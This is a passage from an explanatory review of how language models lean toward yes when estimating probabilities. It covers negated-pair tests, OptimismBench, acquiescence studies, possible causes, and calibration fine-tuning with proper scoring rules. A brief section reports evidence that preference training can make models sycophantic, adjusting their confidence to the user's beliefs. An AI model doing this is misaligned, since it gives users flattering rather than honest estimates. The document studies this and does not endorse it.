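The Brier scores that Pratt and colleagues report imply that about 26% of the events happened, probably 20 of the 78. PaLM 2's mean bias on the original questions was therefore close to zero. It overestimated how often such events happen by about 7 points and leaned toward no by about 7 points. These errors cancelled out, so the mean bias alone would not have revealed either one. On the reversed questions the errors added up, and the forecasts implied that 39.7% of the original events would happen, which is 14 points too high.

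With the simplest prompt, PaLM 2 had a Brier score of 0.122, better than the market's 0.133 and better than with any of the five forecasting strategies the researchers tried, such as breaking an event into steps or starting from base rates. The researchers attributed this score to low forecasts on a question set where most events did not happen. As support, they found that probabilities rose when the prompt asked for a rationale first. The forecasts derived from the reversed questions scored 0.181. A bias of 14 points adds only 0.020 to a Brier score, a third of the difference between 0.181 and 0.122, so those forecasts were also worse in other ways.

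Pratt and colleagues also calculated a "Weighted Brier Score", which averages the mean score for events that happened with the mean score for events that didn't. The market did better on this measure, with 0.175 against 0.196. But the weighted score is not proper, because a forecaster who knows only that 26% of events happen would get the best expected score by answering 50%. The measure therefore penalizes low forecasts even when they are right.

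Overlooked negations could also have lowered PaLM 2's sum. To explain the whole shortfall, the model would have had to overlook the "not" in about 29% of the events. If it had overlooked them at random, the reversed forecasts would have had a Brier score of at least 0.24 instead of 0.18, so a tendency toward low answers probably explains at least part of the shortfall.

### Failed pairs without a direction

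Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, included the negated pair among ten tests of logical consistency. They took questions from Metaculus and the prediction site Manifold, and wrote others from news articles. GPT-4o produced the negated versions, and a further check discarded pairs whose resolution criteria were not true opposites. Most models answered 500 pairs. The researchers scored each pair by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against both answers. For answers $a$ and $b$, this is

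$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

A pair fails if $V$ is at least 0.01, which is roughly the value for answers of 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58% of the pairs from the forecasting sites and on 52% of those from news articles. GPT-4o-mini failed on 43% of the news pairs.

These failure rates don't distinguish a lean toward yes from a lean toward no. Answers of 45% and 65%, as in the worked example, narrowly fail with a score of 0.0105. Answers of 35% and 55% have the same score, although they add up to 0.90 and would indicate a lean toward no.

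Many of the failures may not reflect a lean. When the second question paraphrased the first without negating it, o1-mini failed almost as often, on 56% and 53% of the pairs, so its answers seem to have varied with any change of wording. GPT-4o-mini failed on only 27% of the paraphrased news pairs, so negation did cause additional failures for that model. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes both tests, so passing doesn't prove skill either.

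### What OptimismBench measures

The largest set of negated pairs with a signed result dates from July 2026. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, projects, business, public policy and health. One describes a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics less familiar than others. Each model estimates the probability that the student passes the exam and, in a separate prompt, the probability that the student does not pass. The scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to compare with. The models answered each question five to ten times, and the researchers left out answers of exactly 50, which they treat as refusals. They define the Skew of a scenario as

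$$\text{Skew}=P(\text{success})-\bigl(100-P(\text{failure})\bigr)$$

in percentage points, and call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

Of the 16 models, 14 had a positive average Skew. GLM-4.7-flash had the highest (+16.6), followed by Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-5.4-mini (both +13.1). GPT-5.4 had +10.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro +4.2. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages, while its smaller Haiku 4.5 had +6.1. In another comparison, of 17 models across six languages, each model's Skew had the same sign in every language. When a scenario stated the probability outright, the models repeated it correctly in both directions, so they can work out the probability of an opposite.

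Rearranging the formula gives

$$\text{Skew}=P(\text{success})+P(\text{failure})-100$$

which is the excess of the negated pair, or $2s$. It is positive when the two answers add up to more than 100%, as yes-saying predicts. Swapping the labels "success" and "failure" leaves it unchanged, so it cannot measure a preference for good outcomes. A model that gave every success 90% and every failure 10% would be a thorough optimist with a Skew of zero. The abstract's own example is a model that rates a startup's success at 70% and its failure at 15%. That looks optimistic, but the Skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic.

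Cho and Koshiyama have reasons for speaking of optimism. They build on psychology research showing that people overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones, and their scenarios have a clear good and bad outcome. To test whether the models were trying to please the user, they changed the person in the scenario to "you" or to a close friend. This moved the results by less than two points in the two models they tested, which is fair evidence against flattery. They also split the Skew into two parts, which measure how far the average answers for success and for failure each lie from 50. They call the pattern classical optimism if success is above 50 and failure is below it, and "compound overclaim" if both are above 50. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's positive Skew comes from this joint inflation.

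The split is a better test of optimism than the Skew, but the results do not support the label "optimism". The first two columns of the table are the paper's averages for six models. The last two come from the negated-pair formulas, which separate the lean toward yes from the estimate of success that remains once the lean is removed.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Yes-saying, points | View of success without it |
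|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +6.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +4.9 | 49.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +3.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +2.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +1.9 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −3.9 | 47.3 |

None of the six models fits the paper's definition of classical optimism. GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro count as optimistic by their Skew, yet on average they rated failure as more likely than success. Once the lean toward yes is removed, Gemini 3.1 Pro gives success a slightly lower probability than Sonnet, the supposed pessimist. We can't tell whether any of these forecasts is too hopeful, because the students are invented and have no known pass rate, and 50% is only the middle of the scale. For the same reason, the paper has no basis for calling Sonnet's estimates of failure "near-accurate".

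GPT-5.4-mini's two averages are about the same, which could also happen if the model overlooked the "not". In that case, the Skew would vary between scenarios twice as much as the model's estimates do. The paper's confidence interval implies a standard deviation of only about 9 points for the Skew, so the estimates would need a standard deviation of only about 4.5 points, even though the researchers wrote scenarios for which reasonable estimates range from 20% to 80%. Yes-saying is therefore the more likely explanation.

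Despite its name, OptimismBench is the best evidence so far that recent models say yes too readily when they estimate probabilities. The lean toward yes is half the Skew, so it ranges from about +8 points to −4. OptimismBench uses vignettes with no date, news or resolution criteria, so the lean could be different for questions about world events.

The researchers also compared 11 pretrained models with chat versions of the same models.

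| Model | Pretrained Skew | Chat Skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
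| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the Skew in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama write that it "compresses" the bias in the Qwen models, but in the two smallest the sum moved further from 100%. Some of the comparisons are shaky because the pretrained Llama-3.1 models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time, and the pretrained Mistral model only 11% of the time. Models of the same family also share much of their training, so the five Qwen pairs are not independent tests. The table still shows that post-training can move the Skew by tens of points in either direction.

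### Answering yes or no in words

Survey research on acquiescence studies people who answer with a word, and several studies have tested language models in the same way. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven of them in English. In the neutral version, a model chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void". In other versions, it answered yes or no to questions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

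In English, all five models said "no" to the agree question more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version. Four of the five also seemed to say "no" more often to the disagree question, where "no" means agreement. Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no" whatever it implies. The German and Polish tasks showed no clear pattern.

However, the result for the disagree question depends on an unsuitable comparison. Answering "no" to that question means choosing the first option, but Braun measures the increase in "no" answers against the number of times a model had chosen the second. When asked neutrally, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option for 2,915 of the 3,394 English texts and the second for 479. It answered "no" to the disagree question 1,390 times, which is nearly three times 479 but less than half of the 2,915 that would match its neutral answers.

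The agree and disagree questions form a negated pair, and a consistent model says yes to exactly one of them for each text. Braun's English counts give these shares:

| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27b | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

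By this test, four of the models said yes too often and GPT-4o was almost balanced. Some of the excess may come from models overlooking the "dis-" in "disagree", but Llama-3.3-70B, with 38% and 92%, clearly processed the prefix. The neutral version always listed the same option first, so a model that favours the first item would have chosen it too often. This may have exaggerated the rise in "no" answers to the agree question.

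*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests simple inferences, such as whether someone who is "probably" going to be at a party "might" be there. It balances the right answers by posing each inference in an affirmative and a negated form, with the correct answer switching between yes and no. For each of 29 models, the researchers subtracted the accuracy on questions where "no" was right from the accuracy on questions where "yes" was right, so a positive difference indicates a lean toward yes. The difference was positive for 15 models and negative for 14, and ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B to −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model.

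How often a model says yes also depends on how the negation is worded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said yes to 23.5% of questions beginning "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but to 84.5% of questions with the same meaning beginning "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Hasan and colleagues point out that the second wording can sound like an invitation to agree. The same ambiguity would affect a forecasting question such as "Will the bill not pass?" Asking for the probability that the bill does not pass, which is the form OptimismBench uses, avoids the ambiguity.

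Eleven models appear in both this benchmark and OptimismBench, but only five lean the same way in both. GPT-5.4-mini leans toward no in its one-word answers and toward yes in its probabilities, and Sonnet 4.6 does the reverse. Hasan and colleagues switched off or minimized step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, which may explain some of the disagreement. But a model can, without contradiction, give an event a 40% chance and answer "no" when asked whether it will happen, so there is little reason to expect the two leans to match.

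## Why would a language model lean toward yes?

Psychologists usually explain acquiescence in people as a social habit of agreeing to please an interviewer and avoid friction. Language models could acquire a similar habit in post-training, when developers reward answers that people like. The other candidate causes are the text a model learns from, the news it reads before forecasting, and a possible preference for good outcomes. Asking a model to forecast both an event and its negation helps tell these causes apart, because yes-saying pushes the sum of the two forecasts above 100% and misjudging the event does not.

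### The frequency of "yes" in text

A pretrained model learns to predict the next word. If "yes" follows questions more often than "no" in its training text, the model may put extra probability on "yes" whatever the question is, and would then answer "yes" too often to both a question and its negation. This effect is less certain for forecasts, because a model that answers "60%" never writes the word "yes". But a bias toward certain numbers could have the same effect. If a model often answered 60% because that number is common in text, it would give 60% to both an event and its opposite, for a total of 120%.

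In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) tested whether language models lean toward yes in one-word answers. They were mainly interested in people, who might say yes out of politeness or because "yes" is the more common answer in the language they hear. Language models learn from text without social pressure, so a consistent lean toward yes in models would support the second explanation.

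Bhatt and Ivanova turned two datasets of everyday knowledge into yes-or-no questions, with Yes and No correct equally often. One set has 2,100 questions about whether a thing has a property, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other has 2,056 questions, each with a sentence of context that determines the answer. They tested 16 open models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families on both sets. Half were pretrained models, and half were instruction-tuned versions of those models, trained further to follow instructions. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word and took the more likely one as its answer. They calculated the bias as the number of Yes answers minus the number of No answers, divided by the number of questions.

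When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned toward yes on the property questions, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned toward no on the questions with context. MPT also switched from yes to no on the property questions once the prompt included an instruction and two solved examples. Since the lean changed with both the type of question and the prompt, a general preference for the word "yes" is unlikely to explain it.

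Bhatt and Ivanova also measured each model's preference between "yes" and "no" with no question present, and subtracted it from the model's answers. This should have removed the lean if the frequency of the words in text had caused it. In three of the four combinations of dataset and prompt, the subtraction reversed the average lean, once to about the same size in the opposite direction. In the fourth, it removed only 56% of the lean. A correction fitted to other questions from the same dataset removed almost all of it. The lean therefore seems to depend mostly on the kind of question, and a simple preference for "yes" learned from text is an unlikely explanation, although these were fairly small models giving one-word answers.

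### What people write down and what they leave out

Text could also mislead a model because people write more about what happened than about what didn't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* makes this point about questions written from news articles, and it applies equally to training data. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) says that likely events are underrepresented in text and unlikely ones overrepresented. If a model's probabilities matched frequencies in text rather than in the world, it would overestimate the chance of coups and bankruptcies. It would also underestimate the chance of a year without a coup, so its probabilities for a coup and for no coup would still add up to 100%. Reporting bias could therefore explain a positive mean bias, but not yes-saying.

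The evidence for this is indirect. Models are better at telling possible events from impossible ones than at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and *Event knowledge in large language models* offers reporting bias as one possible reason. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler case, the colors of objects, which writers rarely mention unless they are unusual. Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerate the bias in the text. Liu and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and concluded that very large ones can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Today's models may overcome more of it, though the usual color of a banana is much easier to learn than how often ceasefire talks succeed.

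Scientific papers are a more measurable example. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that language models inherit an overly positive picture of research because journals publish mostly positive results. Lee cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. The odds of a positive result were 24 to 1 in the standard papers and about 0.8 to 1 in the Registered Reports. If selective publication explained the whole difference, a positive result would be about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one. Some of the difference may have other causes, such as researchers choosing riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports.

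Models may absorb this distortion, but that is still a hypothesis. Lee reports no experiment but proposes one using 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. Models would receive only what was known at the start of each trial, such as the drug, the disease and the design, and estimate the probability of success. Lee expects their estimates to be too high for trials that failed.

Lee plans to report AUC and the distribution of forecasts for failed trials. AUC cannot detect a constant lean, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would rate some failed trials highly, so the mean bias over all trials would be a better test. The trials would have to end after the models' training data does, or the results might be in that data. Lee also proposes checking whether models overestimate most in the medical fields whose journals publish the highest share of positive results, which would give better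 evidence about the cause.

The closest data come from Kanke's study of models forecasting their own experiments. Some of the six models forecast too high and others too low. Training on published papers can't explain this difference alone, because all six presumably learned from much the same literature.

### News about a possible event

Reporting bias can also affect forecasters when they make the forecast. A search for news on whether a company will go bankrupt returns mostly articles that discuss bankruptcy, because hardly anyone reports that a company is still solvent. A forecaster who treats the coverage itself as evidence will overestimate the probability of bankruptcy.

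Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, compared forecasts made with and without news on 500 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, of which only 15% resolved Yes. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. In the runs with news, the model wrote search queries, rated the search results, summarized the most relevant articles and made five forecasts, of which the researchers took the median. The articles came from a collection of 17.4 million, and a crawler had saved each one in the 60 days before the forecast date. That date always fell after the models' training data ended, so the outcomes could not easily leak.

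| Model | News | Mean forecast | Mean bias | ECE | Brier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 0.33 | +0.18 | 0.183 | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 0.49 | +0.34 | 0.343 | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Hermes-3-8B | no | 0.42 | +0.27 | 0.270 | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes-3-8B | yes | 0.48 | +0.33 | 0.325 | 0.226 | 0.750 |

News raised Qwen's average forecast by 16 points and Hermes's by 6, but made both models only slightly better at ranking the events. Qwen's Brier score worsened by 0.091. Its mean bias rose from 0.18 to 0.34, which accounts for 0.083 of that (0.34² − 0.18²). With news, Qwen scored no better than someone who always answers 50%. Always answering 15% would have scored 0.127, better than either model did with or without news.

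The published scores imply that Qwen's forecasts spread out. Their standard deviation rose from roughly 18 points to 22, assuming the forecasts for each outcome follow a bell curve. Hedging toward 50% would also raise the average forecast on a set with so few Yes answers, but it would draw the forecasts closer together.

Lu and Zhang also write that the average forecast rose with the number of articles, from 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. The 0.20 does not match the 0.33 in their table. It may cover only the questions for which the search found no relevant articles, and those could be about less likely events.

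A control condition gives some idea of how the articles affect forecasts apart from the case they make. The researchers told Qwen to write five articles on each question, giving equal weight to developments on both sides, and added these to the collection. The average forecast rose by 3.6 points for Qwen and 2.9 points for Hermes, and by 7 points for Qwen when the prompt stressed base rates. Two identical runs of Qwen without these articles differed by 6 points on a typical question, but such differences go in both directions and mostly cancel out over 500 questions. Hedging toward 50% cannot explain the 3.6-point and 2.9-point increases, because they moved the averages from just below 50% to just above it.

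However, the articles may not have been as balanced as the instructions required. Lu and Zhang print only one, which accompanies a question about whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent. It reports subpoenas, irregularities and past failures to hold enough reserves. Anyone who believed it would have good reason to raise the probability of insolvency, so part of the increase in the control condition may be a sensible response to the text.

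The study doesn't show whether news biases a model toward yes, because the researchers asked each question in only one direction. If a model takes coverage of a bankruptcy as evidence for bankruptcy, its forecast that the company will stay solvent should fall, and the two forecasts will add up to 100%. If it takes any article on the topic as support for whatever the question names, both forecasts will rise. Asking the same questions in negated form, with the same articles, would distinguish these two cases.

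Larger models also respond strongly to small additions to a prompt. In a side experiment for OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of favorable or unfavorable context to their scenarios, for example that a founder had ten years of industry experience or had never run a startup. The favorable sentence raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, while the unfavorable one lowered them by 7 to 10. This could mean the models give more weight to good news, or just that the favorable sentences were stronger.

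*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that recent news articles improved accuracy on some questions and reduced it on others, where models relied too heavily on rumors or the latest developments. In tests by Liptay and colleagues, the best agents of early 2026 had biases of at most about 11 points when they did their own research, so a current frontier model would probably show far less bias than the 34 points for Qwen with news.

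### What post-training rewards

In the best-known form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer agreeable answers, the model may learn to favor whatever the user mentions, and its forecasts for both an event and its opposite would rise. If they prefer confident answers, the model may become overconfident and move its forecasts away from 50%, so an event with a true probability of 26% might get 10% and its opposite 90%. The two forecasts still add up to 100%, and on a question set where most answers are No, the average forecast is too low. Research on whether post-training harms calibration mostly concerns confidence, so most of it is not evidence for a lean toward yes.

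*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts OpenAI's classic 2023 finding that pretrained models such as the one behind GPT-4 are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that post-training made their calibration worse even where it improved accuracy.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple published the most thorough recent replication, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They asked models open-ended questions from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, drew 50 answers to each question, and grouped answers with the same meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was right. In more than 650 such evaluations of models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, nearly all the pretrained models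 were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining loss, which is the negative of the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in one of two answers on a group of questions but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would improve its expected log score from −0.696 to −0.673. If the model can tell in advance which answer it is likely to give, this adjustment is easy to learn, and pretraining should produce it. Preference training doesn't encourage the same adjustment, because it rewards the answer people like rather than an accurate probability.

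A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B fits this explanation. The pretrained version and one trained to imitate example answers had both learned from a proper score. They were better calibrated than the third, which had been trained further with direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration, even in pretrained models. On mathematics problems it made them underconfident, because the most common answer was right far more often than its share of the 50 answers suggested.

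Preference learning may not be the only cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether models can produce random answers in stated proportions. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all did worse after instruction tuning, including a Mistral model whose developers describe no training on preferences. The task involves no forecasting, though, and neither this study nor the one by Nakkiran and colleagues covers the probabilities that a model states in words or numbers, which are what forecasting researchers collect.

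Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is more relevant to a lean toward yes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that learning from human feedback can increase sycophancy, so that a model adjusts its confidence to the user's beliefs. But a forecasting question rarely reveals what the user believes. And on one test, instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when the same answer came from the user, which is the opposite of deferring. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines whether the chat format itself causes this, since chat models tend to open with words such as "Certainly" or "Sure".

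Comparisons of models before and after post-training show that it can shift the lean in either direction. In OptimismBench, the Llama models leaned more toward yes after post-training, and the Qwen models leaned more toward no. Bhatt and Ivanova found that instruction-tuned models were on average less biased than their pretrained versions, on both datasets and with both prompts. The average difference was between 0.04 and 0.17, on a scale where 1 means always giving the same answer.

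Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in 2025 that the models they tested, except GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" to questions about moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could change which action a model endorsed. The human participants showed no such bias. According to the news site 404 Media, the researchers suspect that companies introduced or amplified the models' bias while training them to behave as good chatbots.

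Post-training may also make a model's answers depend more on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 varied its answers more across paraphrases of a question than the pretrained version did. Sensitivity to wording could make answers to negated pairs inconsistent without creating a lean toward yes or no. Similarly, o1-mini failed paraphrased pairs almost as often as negated ones.

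### Wishful thinking

Models may also have learned people's habit of overestimating the chance of outcomes they want. This optimism would still let the probabilities for a question and its negation add up to 100%, and its effect on the mean bias would depend on how many questions ask whether a welcome event will happen.

Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 for the habit. Each prompt described an uncertain event and gave its probability as estimated from simulations, such as a blue ball coming out of an urn in 50% of 100 trials. The events were urn draws, hurricanes, football games and games of quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books. The researchers varied how desirable the outcome was and whether the model was told to imagine itself in the situation or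 play a named character. They repeated each condition ten times.

Most answers stayed close to the stated probability. The researchers saw a clear pattern in only two cases, both in sports when the model was playing a character. With a stated probability of 50%, Sonnet 3.7 gave an average of 66.5% to a highly desirable football result and 40% to a highly undesirable one. DeepSeek V3 gave 62.5% and 33% to the corresponding quidditch results. Without a role, the estimates stayed at 50%. Hoping for a team to win is part of playing a supporter, so these models may have been acting the character well.

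In a second experiment, the researchers used only the urn, but tested more models and tried to bring out the bias. They told the models to let the character's emotions guide them, and in one version added that the character felt "really hopeful about the outcome". Three models then showed wishful thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 61.5% to desirable draws and 38.5% to undesirable ones, equally far from 50%, as expected from optimism. It also raised its estimate when the outcome had no consequences for the character, as did GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 3, so the word "hopeful" alone was apparently enough to raise their estimates.

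These experiments are good evidence that the models don't distort a probability they have just read, which agrees with the results of Cho and Koshiyama. But forecasting questions seldom state a probability. A fairer test would use world events that people clearly want or fear, with known outcomes and no probability in the prompt.

Models overestimate their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), they kept predicting success rates above 50% after seeing that they had failed half of their earlier tasks. They may be poor judges of difficulty. Calling this wishful thinking would require evidence that they predict success because it is the better outcome.

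### Tested causes and conjectures

Retrieved news has the most direct experimental support as a cause of overestimation. Adding articles raised the average forecast on the same questions, but only in two small models, and possibly without any yes-saying. Experimental evidence also suggests that post-training can change a model's lean by a large amount, and it is the most likely source of yes-saying itself. It is unknown which part of post-training matters or why the direction of the lean differs between developers. Experiments have found little sign of a general preference for the word "yes" or of unprompted wishful thinking, but they did not involve forecasts of world events. Reporting bias and publication bias may also inflate forecasts, but this is still conjecture.

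## How does fine-tuning on resolved questions change the probabilities?

Developers can use calibration fine-tuning without knowing why a model leans toward yes. Most recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from a numerical reward for each one.

### From dated news to a weight update

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe a version that needs no human-written questions. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that generates training data of this kind. They generated yes-or-no questions about future events using only news articles published up to a cutoff date. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read news from after the cutoff and recorded whether each event occurred. The researchers discarded questions it couldn't resolve with confidence and trained on 5,120 of the rest.

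During training, Qwen3-32B receives a question and news from before the cutoff, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a probability. It does this four times per question, and the forecasts differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. Each forecast receives a log score based on the recorded outcome. Training then makes the texts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. This applies to every word of the reasoning and to the final number, so the model can learn to reason differently as well as to write lower numbers.

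Because the events are in the past, nobody has to wait for an outcome. In one example from the scoring-rule study by Turtel and colleagues, the question is whether the Trump administration would announce the suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model receives articles published up to 15 January, and later articles provide the outcome. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B with eight forecasts per question. They used LoRA, a common way to save computing power, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

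In both studies the researchers supply the news, so the model doesn't learn to search for it. *FutureWorld* (2026) includes search in the training, which uses a continuing stream of live questions and rewards based on their outcomes.

### Keeping the outcome out of sight

A model that can find the answer to a question during training earns the best reward by reporting it, and learns little about forecasting. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two forms of leakage. In feature leakage, the input contains information from after the forecast date. In parametric leakage, the model has already seen the outcome in its pretraining data. To guard against feature leakage, *Future-as-Label* excludes articles with missing or ambiguous publication times. To guard against parametric leakage, it uses only events that resolved after the model's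 training data ended.

A news article's publication date can also be wrong, so Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used OpenAI's o3 to look for test questions whose news contained information that nobody should have had on the forecast date, and removed those questions.

Even the forecast date can reveal the answer, because questions that resolve long before their deadline almost always resolve Yes. If researchers set the forecast date by counting back from the day of resolution, a long gap between that date and the deadline suggests that the event happened. Halawi and colleagues avoided this by spacing their forecast dates between a question's opening and closing dates, regardless of when it resolved. An earlier study, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025), collected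 news 14 days before each question resolved and put both the current date and the closing date in the prompt, so its model may have been able to use the gap as a clue. A model that learned to treat a distant deadline as a sign of Yes would overestimate the probability of Yes on live questions, where the gap doesn't indicate the outcome.

Training on the same question twice is another risk, because on the second pass the model would already have learned the outcome. For this reason, the reinforcement learning experiments of 2025 used each question only once, in chronological order. The scoring-rule study used 200 batches of 32 questions, or 6,400 in all, which is less than one pass through its 7,076 training questions.

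The split between training and test questions needs similar care. In *Future-as-Label*, the training forecasts run to 30 January 2025 and the test forecasts start on 1 February. Some questions take several weeks to resolve, so a few training outcomes probably date from the test period. The 2025 experiments required every test forecast to come after the last training outcome.

The recorded outcomes may themselves be biased toward Yes or No. Turtel and colleagues argue in *Future-as-Label* that mistakes by the model that resolves the questions only add noise, because it never sees the forecasts. But those mistakes could still mostly favor one answer. If the model marked 5% of the true Nos as Yes and made no other errors, a set in which 27% of events occurred would be recorded as 30.7% Yes, and training would teach the forecaster the higher rate.

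### Why an honest probability earns the most

Let $q$ be the chance of the event given everything in the prompt, and $p$ the probability that the model reports. The Brier reward is the negative of the Brier score, so its expected value is

$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2=-p^2+2pq-q=-(p-q)^2-q(1-q)$$

Only $-(p-q)^2$ depends on the report, so the expected reward is highest at $p=q$.

For the log score, the expected reward is $L(p)=q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, and its slope is

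$$L'(p)=\frac{q}{p}-\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is positive when $p$ is below $q$ and negative when it is above, so the expected reward again peaks at $p=q$. For a forecast of 2% on an event with a 10% chance, the Brier slope, $2(q-p)$, is 0.16 and the log slope is about 4.1, so the log score corrects errors near 0% and 100% much more strongly. Training with different proper scores can therefore produce different forecasters, and Turtel and colleagues compare five of them.

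A plausible score need not be proper. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Its expected value is

$$q(1-p)+(1-q)p=q+(1-2q)p$$

If $q$ is below one half, this is smallest at $p=0$. The model would therefore do best by giving every unlikely event a probability of 0 and every likely one a probability of 1. Some of the training methods below have the same problem in a less obvious form.

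### How forecasts compete within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from work on mathematical reasoning, compares the forecasts that a model makes on the same question. In the form used in *Future-as-Label*, the advantage of forecast $i$ is its reward minus the average reward of the $K$ forecasts in its group:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}R_j$$

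The weights $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the probability that the model produces the text $\tau_i$, including both reasoning and forecast. A positive advantage makes the text more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model gives forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for an event with a true chance of 30%. Each forecast's expected advantage is 0.7 times its advantage if the question resolves No, plus 0.3 times its advantage if it resolves Yes.

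| Forecast | Brier advantage if No | Brier advantage if Yes | Expected Brier advantage | Expected log advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.08 | +0.18 |
| 0.4 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.08 | +0.18 |
| 0.6 | −0.06 | +0.14 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.16 | −0.38 |

The forecasts of 0.2 and 0.4 have the same expected Brier advantage because they are equally far from 0.3. The forecast of 0.8 becomes less likely, so the model's average forecast starts to fall from 50%.

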